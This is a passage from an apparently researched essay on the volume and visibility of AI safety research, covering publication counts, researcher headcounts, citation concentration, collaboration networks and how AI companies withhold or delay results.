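ETO's estimates leave out articles published only in Chinese and research that was never made public. They also include some false positives from the classifier. These errors affect the size of the count more than its growth, as long as they occur at about the same rate every year.

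ETO has since added figures for 2019–2024, broken down by country. The United States accounts for 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of 55,000 to 58,000. This period replaces 2018 with 2024, so if the method stayed the same, at least 10,000 more safety articles were published in 2024 than in 2018. But the country tables don't include safety's share of AI research, so we can't tell from them whether the 2% share has changed.

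The safety literature has grown very unevenly across countries. Between 2019 and 2024, annual output grew by 66% in the United States, 119% in the United Kingdom, 139% in Germany, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a low base. Someone who mainly follows American laboratories and English-language forums could easily underestimate how fast the literature is growing.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

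A 2026 count of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences gives a very different impression. It covers ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety (risks from frontier models and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

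The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, especially steeply between 2023 and 2024. The number of safety papers grew from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS.

The starting figure of nine papers is almost certainly too low by most people's definition of safety. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, was already popular in 2019, and the three conferences accepted far more than nine papers about it, so the classifier must not have counted most of them as safety. A broader definition would give a higher share in 2019 and therefore slower growth.

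False positives, on the other hand, are unlikely to explain much of the rise. Safety's share in 2019 was only 0.3%, so the classifier can have wrongly labelled at most about 0.3% of ordinary papers as safety papers that year. False positives could produce the trend only if the classifier had become much less reliable on newer papers. That could have happened to some extent if authors began using words like "alignment" and "safety" in abstracts on other topics, but it would take a lot of mislabelling to raise the share from 0.3% to 8.3%.

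The safety papers are mostly about a few subjects:

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
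| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control (limiting the harm an uncooperative model could do) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Seven other subjects | 116 | 5% |

The last row combines multi-agent safety, agent foundations, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, model organisms, biological risk and AI welfare.

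Some of this work is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. Alignment training in particular often makes a model both safer and more useful to customers. Leaving out all 457 alignment training papers would reduce safety's overall share from 4.2% to 3.4%, so the result does not depend on how one classifies them. The numbers near the bottom are small partly because much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the count excludes.

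Most of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations. The same team searched the full texts of roughly 2,300 papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and about 600 had at least one. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change this conclusion.

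Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is acknowledged in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

This is good for the volume of safety work but makes the work harder to follow. A researcher who relies on colleagues and safety newsletters will probably hear about papers from well-known safety groups, but the other 84% of safety papers come from people who may not be in those circles.

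### Why the two counts differ

The 2% and 8.3% shares describe different collections of papers in different years, so they don't necessarily conflict. The difference in definitions cannot explain the gap, because ETO's definition is broader and should give the higher share, but its share is the lower one.

The two figures differ partly because ETO's 2% covers research only up to 2023, and the conference share rose most sharply just after that. The venues probably explain much of the rest. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish a large part of the research on language models, which most current safety work is about. ETO's corpus also includes the many papers that apply AI to medicine, engineering and other subjects, whose authors seldom have a reason to write about safety.

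ETO's count is good evidence that safety remained a tiny part of AI research as a whole until 2023, and the conference count is good evidence that it has since become a substantial part of research at the leading conferences. Neither shows what has happened to safety's share of all AI research since 2023. That share has probably risen, because the leading conferences tend to influence what other researchers work on, but a new ETO figure would be much better evidence.

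Safety's share of papers can rise while the number of unread capabilities papers also grows. The conference figures imply roughly 3,000 papers on other subjects in 2019 and 11,000 in 2026. Annual output therefore rose by about 8,000 papers on other subjects, compared with about 990 on safety. Safety research is clearly keeping pace at these conferences when measured by its share of papers, but judging whether safety researchers can read what everyone else produces requires comparing the number of papers with the number of safety researchers.

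### How many safety researchers there are

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, according to the most detailed public headcount, with 300 doing technical research and 100 working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. By September 2025, the total had grown to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The headcount's author listed organisations known for safety work, found more with an AI search tool, and estimated the number of staff at each from its website. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures gives growth of 21% a year.

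The most serious objection from commenters was that the list counts only people at safety organisations, while many people study safety elsewhere, especially in universities and in Chinese research institutes. The author agreed. The conference count strongly supports this objection, since 804 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 had no detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

Other errors inflate the count. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks in question. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. But the list omits far more university researchers than these errors add, so the true figure is probably well above 600.

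One commenter thought growth might be levelling off in 2025 because the last point on the curve was low. The author replied that the year was not over and that newly founded organisations were still missing from the list. The author's previous forecast had predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, but the new list had 620.

### Papers per researcher

In September 2026, Contaldi found 6,008 papers listed under cs.AI, 5,730 under cs.LG and 2,880 under cs.CL. These add up to 14,618, but papers listed in more than one category are counted more than once. The number of distinct papers is between 6,008 (if every cs.LG and cs.CL paper is also in cs.AI) and 14,618 (if no paper is in more than one category). Computer science as a whole had 19,618 papers, counting each once.

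The table divides these by 620 technical researchers, and by 750, which allows for another year of growth at 21%.

| Papers in September 2026 | Number | Per researcher, with 620 | Per researcher, with 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI categories, complete overlap | 6,008 | 10 | 8 |
| Three AI categories, no overlap | 14,618 | 24 | 19 |
| All computer science | 19,618 | 32 | 26 |

If technical safety researchers divided the papers in the main AI categories among themselves, each would have 8 to 24 a month, or at most about one per working day. Reading the abstracts, at a minute each, would take less than half an hour a month. If the headcount misses half of the people who work on safety, each person's share would be half as large.

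The number of papers per researcher is probably growing, but slowly. Contaldi's 2026 growth rates, applied to the September figures, suggest that the three categories together are growing by about 30% a year. If the number of researchers grows by 21% a year, papers per researcher rise by about 8% a year and double in roughly nine years. The pessimistic answer depends on papers growing faster than readers, and on these figures they do. But the difference is small enough that a more accurate count of researchers could reverse this finding, especially since safety papers from outside the known organisations are multiplying so quickly.

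In practice, researchers don't divide up the papers. They read what is close to their own work, and many read the same famous papers. Suppose that 620 researchers each read 20 papers a month from the three categories, and that half of these readings duplicate someone else's. They would read 6,200 different papers, or at least 42% of the total. If they each read only five, the figure could be as low as 11%. The field could therefore read everything, but only if its members read a lot of capabilities research and avoid duplicating one another's reading.

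## Whether attention goes to the papers that matter

Records of who reads what are scarce, so it is hard to tell how much researchers duplicate one another's reading. Most studies of attention instead count citations to measure attention concentration, the degree to which citations and readers go to a small share of papers.

### How to measure concentration

Suppose ten papers have 100 citations among them:

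| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 60 |

The simplest measure is the share of citations that go to the top papers. Here the top 10% is a single paper, which has 60% of the citations. The less-cited half of the papers has 4%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income and wealth, takes every paper into account. Number the papers from the least to the most cited, and let cᵢ be the citations of paper i out of n. Then

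G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · cᵢ / (n · Σ cᵢ).

The weight 2i − n − 1 runs from −9 for the least-cited paper here to 9 for the most-cited one, so citations to highly cited papers raise G and citations to rarely cited ones lower it. If every paper had ten citations, the weights would cancel out and G would be 0. In the example, the numerator is 728 and the denominator is 1,000, so G is about 0.73. If one paper had all 100 citations, G would be 0.9, and with more papers this maximum gets closer to 1.

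Citations are highly concentrated even among papers by the same person. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, calculated an average Gini coefficient of 0.81 for citations to the articles of leading scientists such as Richard Feynman. The most-cited 10% of the articles had 71% of the citations, and the less-cited half had 2.7%. So an author's fame can't fully explain the concentration.

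None of these measures shows whether the most-cited papers are the ones that matter. If the paper with 60 citations swapped citation counts with a paper that had none, the top share and the Gini coefficient would stay the same.

### Concentration in machine learning

The ten-paper example is roughly as unequal as a real conference. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected citations for 60,406 papers from seven leading AI and language-processing conferences between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficients mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8. At ICLR, the average paper had 230 citations but the median paper had 35. At NeurIPS, 283 papers (1.5%) had at least 1,000 citations, so together they account for at least 12% of the conference's 2.4 million citations.

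A low Gini coefficient isn't necessarily a good sign. IJCAI, a general AI conference, had the lowest values of the seven, apparently because hardly any of its papers attracted much attention.

The share of the papers with no citations ranged from 0.9% at ACL, a language-processing conference, to 3.7% at IJCAI. Between 81% and 94% of each conference's papers had at least one citation from another paper at a leading conference. This is encouraging for safety-relevant results, which may need only a few hundred readers. But all these papers had passed peer review at selective conferences, unlike much of what appears on arXiv, and one citation may be only a passing mention.

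The evidence on whether concentration is increasing is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' data, most conferences became more equal until about 2019–2021 and then less equal again. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer trend across 7.2 million computer science papers. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), and then fell slightly. The paper also measures how unequally researchers used keywords, taking the ten most distinctive from each abstract. The Gini coefficient for keywords had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

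Some of this may reflect computer scientists moving into AI from other parts of the discipline. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, and Lu and colleagues detected 918,862 changes of subfield, 54% of which ended in AI. If more computer scientists work on AI, the keywords of the whole discipline will converge even if AI research is as varied as before. Ma and colleagues compare papers within a conference, which avoids this problem, so their results are a better guide to AI research itself, at least for selective venues.

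### What the average says about safety papers

ETO found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, the figures were 33 and 16. The safety average probably fell because the update added many articles from 2023, which had had little time to be cited.

These averages don't show whether people read most safety papers. In the ten-paper example, the average is 10 citations, but eight of the papers have fewer. At an average of 28 citations, ETO's 45,000 safety articles would have about 1.26 million in total. If the top 1% averaged 1,400 citations, they would account for half of the total, and the other 99% would average about 14, below the figure for AI as a whole. We don't know how close the real distribution is to this one, because ETO's summary gives no median or Gini coefficient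 for safety articles.

The comparison with AI as a whole is also hard to interpret. Much safety research is about language models, a crowded subject where papers collect citations quickly, whereas the figure for all AI includes applications in slower-moving fields. A safety paper on language models could easily be cited more than the average AI paper but less than other papers on language models.

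According to ETO, American authors contributed to 30% of safety articles but 44% of the most-cited tenth. So about 15% of articles with American authors reached the top tenth, as did about 15% of those with Chinese authors and 9% of those with European authors.

Some papers may deserve their neglect. In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, Corm, a former quantitative trader, describes building a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers. Corm had the impression that most of them were not substantive and that academics had written them to build their reputations, but also found good datasets "hidden away in not famous papers". The database itself relies on citations to find papers. Corm started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as safety papers. A relevant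 paper that cited just two of the original 350 would be included only if somebody submitted it by hand.

### Whether safety researchers work in separate circles

Researchers also hear about papers from the people they work with, so results may spread slowly between groups that seldom collaborate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for such a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias and unfairness.

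Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked whether each paper belonged, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. This gave 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

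In one study of safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. Links between the two communities depended on few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

The first figure probably overstates the divide. Authors get their labels from their papers, so people who write a safety paper together will tend to have the same label whatever the rest of the field is like. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling breaks this built-in connection as well as any real separation. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists, which doesn't suggest two closed camps.

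The second figure is less remarkable because the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths in the baseline with shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile because the top 1%'s share fell to 13.2% when they removed the 50 best-connected authors, but the same removal with shuffled labels lowered it to 14.1%. Any field with a few very prolific collaborators would look fragile on this test.

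The evidence on distance is more useful. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. So there seems to be a modest gap, and a safety researcher may hear a little later about an ethics paper on, say, making models explain their decisions. But researchers can also read and cite people they have never written with, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, so the study doesn't show that safety researchers miss such papers.

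A smaller study by social science PhD students suggests that safety research is fairly well connected internally. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped 200 prominent safety papers by 1,815 authors and found that over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than leading universities because they collaborated less with other institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and expert reading lists. Commenters pointed out that this leaves out hundreds of papers from fellowship programmes, whose authors may be less well connected.

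Neither study includes the links between safety and capabilities researchers, which matter more for a result like the ROME incident.

### Which organisations and topics draw attention

A few companies get most of the citations in generative AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. It divided each paper and its citations among institutions by their share of the authors, so OpenAI got half the credit for a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four.

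| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. The pattern also holds for the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. But at the main machine learning conferences, researchers from these three companies appear on at most a tenth of safety papers.

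The true gap may be even larger. OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but the dataset instead contained an early version that had no citation data. Counting them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

Company papers may get more citations because they are better, because the companies are famous, or because they describe models that other researchers want to study. After controlling for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper's odds of being in the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper. This shows that topic is not the main reason, but it doesn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of fame.

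Research is also spread unevenly across topics. Company safety research is mostly about aligning and testing models before release, while universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a model, such as misinformation, errors in medical or financial settings, manipulation of users and copyright violations. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of these risks. They found six company papers and 16 university papers on risks to users' behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery.

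A keyword search of abstracts will miss some relevant work, so these shares may be too low. They are also shares of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety.

Papers on these risks received about 4% of the companies' citations and 6% of the universities', almost exactly in line with their share of papers, so readers don't seem to be ignoring them. Researchers are writing too few of them, and better reading lists or search tools would do little to fix that. Strauss and colleagues, who treat the shortage as a lack of research attention, blame commercial incentives and outsiders' lack of access to data about how people use deployed models.

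### A failure or a sensible filter

Concentrating attention on a few papers could still be a reasonable response to having too much to read. If most papers add little, as Billard and colleagues found in robotics, researchers should ignore most of them. Well-known papers also give a field shared methods and examples, so some overlap in what researchers read is useful.

The best evidence that reputation works as a filter comes from Chen and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their recommender, KnowMe Paper Radar, scores a new paper by how well it matches the reader's topics, then raises the score if one of its authors has a strong track record. They argue that established researchers have reputations to protect, so their involvement is a sign of quality even before a new paper has any citations.

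Chen and colleagues chose their method before looking up the early citations of 10,386 language-model papers from September and October 2026. They counted a paper as a hit if its citations ranked in the top tenth for its month. Of the 301 papers with an author from their list of established researchers, 22.6% were hits, compared with 11.5% of similar papers without one.

A known name may predict citations because people cite names they recognise, whether or not the paper is good. Chen and colleagues found that the ratio between the two groups barely changed when they excluded self-citations, and fell only from 1.97 to 1.83 when they counted only citations by other people at other institutions. They also looked at papers where an author's name matched the list but they couldn't confirm that it was the same person. These papers had a smaller advantage. Chen and colleagues argue that if fame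 alone were responsible, the advantage would have been the same, since readers see the same names.

The last check is less convincing than it looks, because researchers usually know their field well enough not to mistake a stranger for a famous colleague with the same name. When Chen and colleagues measured acceptance at a leading conference instead of citations, papers by established researchers did no better, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage or disadvantage. Chen and colleagues accept that merit and attention "stay entangled" in their data.

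Chen and colleagues also counted citations on 22 November, when 80% of the October papers still had none, so a paper could reach the top tenth and count as a hit with very few. Early counts leave out results that the field recognises only years later.

Even if the goal is to find papers that are cited early, selecting by reputation misses most of them. A reader who looked only at papers by established researchers would have found 68 of the 790 hits (8.6%). KnowMe limits this loss by using reputation only to reorder relevant papers, but the benefit in September and October was small. Hits made up 1.1 percentage points more of the top tenth of its list than when it ranked papers by relevance alone, and the margin of error included zero. The list also kept only 73% of the hits by newcomers that the relevance ranking had found, below the 80% minimum that Chen and colleagues set when designing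 KnowMe.

Presentation also affects citations, though apparently not by much. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that abstracts in the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored only 2.1 points higher on the Flesch readability scale than those in the least-cited tenth.

Lu and colleagues argue that concentration is harmful even if the famous papers deserve their fame. They say it may be an efficient way to develop the current approach, but the next breakthrough will probably combine ideas that this approach has left out, and a field that converges completely will have fewer of those. To measure active ideas, they counted the nouns in regular use in computer science abstracts. The number rose to a new level after the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, then dipped a little. After the Transformer, it rose higher and dipped more sharply. This is weak evidence for their argument, because a noun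 can disappear when researchers settle on a different word, and Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data since large language models arrived to draw a firm conclusion.

Most citations come from people trying to build better systems, so citation counts mainly reflect what those people find useful. A paper with an alarming side finding but mediocre test scores might get no attention. Concentrated attention can therefore work well for capabilities research but badly for safety. Reputation is a sensible way to choose which new methods to learn about, but there is little reason to expect that researchers can use it to find safety-relevant results in papers about other things.

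### Whether AI tools narrow research

AI tools could concentrate attention or spread it more widely. The best-known evidence that they concentrate it is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. The study used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, relied on AI methods. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75%, and its classifications closely matched those of expert judges on a sample.

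Using AI seemed to benefit individual scientists. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's text into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared batches of AI papers with batches of other papers and found that the AI batches spread out 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people work around one famous result without building on each other's work. Citations were also more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers.

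This evidence doesn't fully support the headline claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after it adopted AI. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could place them closer together even if their subjects were just as varied. AI users also publish more, so they might cover a wider range of topics in total even if each batch of their papers covers a slightly narrower one. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

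Other researchers have reached more positive conclusions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, although this depended on how researchers used it. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) pointed out that a narrower range of topics and less engagement between scientists need not be bad. Hao and colleagues themselves mention that overlapping work can help researchers replicate results and put them to practical use.

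The effect may also depend on how capable the tools are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a theoretical model by the economist Gans in which moderately capable AI makes incremental work easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI leads them towards more novel research. Hao and colleagues mostly studied the years before large language models, so today's tools could have a different effect. They could also narrow attention in new ways, for example if models that help write papers all tend to suggest the same references, a possibility that *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) examines.

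Hao and colleagues left out computer science, so their results apply to AI safety only by analogy. Their explanation is the part most likely to carry over. They found that scientists' use of AI on a topic had little to do with its popularity or funding priority, and much more to do with how much data was available. In AI safety, anyone with access to a model can generate data on how to trick it into giving forbidden answers, but data on how deployed systems affect their users mostly stays inside companies. If the same pattern holds, AI tools will speed up the first kind of research much more than the second, and the shortage of papers that Strauss and colleagues found will get worse.

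## Results that are never published, or appear only in company reports and forums

AI companies withhold some results and publish others in places that paper searches seldom cover. If these results matter most, safety researchers would gain little from reading more papers. A better search tool can help them find results on obscure company blogs, but not results that companies have withheld or not yet released.

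### Publication rules at AI companies

The Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer papers today. DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

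The reported motive was commercial. Investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, and DeepMind had become central to Google's plans for making money from AI. But according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind's stated reason was that researchers waste less effort if they know early what they can publish. DeepMind also pointed out that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

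Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models did worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is the most worrying detail in the coverage for safety researchers. If it is true, the missing papers are not a random sample, and even someone who read everything DeepMind published would get too favourable an impression of both companies' models. This article and the others on DeepMind's publication rules all retell one newspaper story based largely on unnamed sources, and DeepMind may have changed the rules since.

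Staff at other companies have made similar complaints. Six people told The Information that projects from Meta's research division, FAIR, now needed stricter internal review before release, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In December 2025, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. The dispute was about economic research, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats unflattering safety tests.

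### Results withheld for security

Companies can also have good safety reasons not to publish. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they discovered the weaknesses. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

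The government went further and asked the companies to pause this work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. OpenAI's chief research officer had already told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, according to a report by The Information cited in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

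Withholding the methods is probably right, since replacing the internet's encryption takes years and an attacker could use a published method in the meantime. It also does limited harm to safety research, because researchers mainly need to know that unreleased models can find weaknesses in encryption. The companies have now disclosed this, although VandeHei reports that they had been discussing it privately with the government since the summer. But without details of how much computing power or human help the models needed, outsiders can't easily estimate when publicly available models will be able to do the same.

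VandeHei also reports that the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The reasons for those decisions would be useful to safety researchers, but the government keeps the process secret.

### How much companies leave unpublished

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they withhold, because outsiders have no full list of their results. Counts of company papers are a poor substitute. The best-known recent count is by John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford University, and his colleagues. According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), they searched for papers by all 317 private AI companies that had been valued at over $1 billion and existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding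 author.

More than half of the 317 companies had no such papers. The others had 2,077 in total. Together, the companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

These figures overstate the companies' secrecy because the study did not count blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told the Chinese outlet that start-ups work too fast for peer review and often publish on their blogs instead. Ghosh cares less about where a result appears than about whether the company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check it.

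AI companies also withhold some results deliberately. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, contrasted them with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the Transformer as the classic cautionary example, because Google patented parts of it but nobody pays Google to use it.

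This reasoning applies most strongly to methods for making the best models more capable. Lennart Finke, whose count of company publications is described below, assumed that outsiders would see at least the successful results after about six months. A commenter replied that the leading companies rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work. The commenter gave no evidence, but the reports about DeepMind suggest the same thing. Safety researchers therefore probably can't learn from papers how the newest models are trained, however good their search tools are.

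### System cards, blogs and forum posts

Much of what companies publish about their models appears in system cards, also called model cards, which describe a model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Companies usually release them on their own websites, along with blog posts about particular experiments. Researchers also post results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A search limited to arXiv and conference proceedings will miss anything that appears only in these places.

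Such results can still spread quickly. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Alpöge announced it on X during the World Cup final, without a preprint, and the post had more than 39 million views by 27 July. The ROME incident appeared in an arXiv paper but went largely unnoticed for two months. Being on arXiv is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to reach the people who need it. But few results are as surprising or as easy to explain as Alpöge's, and a more ordinary finding in a blog post can be forgotten within days.

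### Two counts of company safety research

Attempts to count companies' safety work show how easily a search can miss these sources. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a January 2026 collection of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which began in 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash estimated, from the titles alone, the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share over time.

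OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's had clearly fallen. Finke suggested that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally. But the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the count is weak evidence about which company devotes a larger share of its work to safety.

The fall in Anthropic's safety share may not be real either. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over time, its share would have appeared to fall even if it was doing as much safety work as before. Finke agreed to add the blog in a second version. The comparison with DeepMind is skewed because DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to Gemini.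 It can publish this research without helping competitors, and these papers lower its safety share.

An earlier review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covered safety papers from the same three companies. The team searched arXiv titles for particular keywords and collected papers linked from the companies' websites. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers into categories and corrected the results where necessary.

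A commenter who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work found that the map had missed about half of it. They listed three missing papers, two more that would qualify under a broader definition, and two forum posts. The forum posts were of a similar standard to Anthropic's regular interpretability updates, which the map included because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. So the amount of research a company appeared to do depended partly on which of its work it called papers.

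The Institute's team acknowledged the limitation but did not add the missing papers, because neither search had found them and adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. That rule is sensible for comparing companies, but an index meant to help people find research should include every relevant paper that anyone points out. Another commenter asked for a flowchart of the search, which systematic reviewers usually provide. It would have helped readers see which sources the team had not covered.

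### Safety work from outside the companies

Gaps in what these companies publish might not matter much if most safety papers come from elsewhere. One commenter on the Institute's map argued that the map's roughly 90 papers were a tiny number compared with what had appeared on arXiv over the same period. The commenter would not have been surprised to find more than 90 outside papers just on unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge. In the later conference count, researchers from the three companies appear on at most a tenth of the safety papers, which supports the commenter's argument.

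Outside researchers also work on subjects that companies neglect. The map includes no company papers on controlling uncooperative models. It also suggests that companies might avoid experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave, because the results could encourage regulation. In such cases, companies may have no results to withhold because they never did the research.

The number of published papers is a good reply to the claim that most safety research is hidden, but it reveals little about how important those papers are. Academics can study released models, but they can't test unreleased ones, read a company's internal incident reports or see how millions of people use its models. The companies hold nearly all of this evidence, so no number of outside papers can replace it.

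### Results that arrive late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety tests. A safety report followed weeks later, and one AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international pledges on AI safety (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they called the release "a dangerous precedent".

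Timing matters more for a system card than for most papers, because people start relying on a model as soon as it is available. A delay of a few weeks may leave outside researchers without the test results when they most need them. The embargo reported at DeepMind lasts six months, about three times as long as the ROME account went unnoticed. An automated search could find an embargoed paper on the day it came out, but not during the six months before.

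### What better indexing could recover

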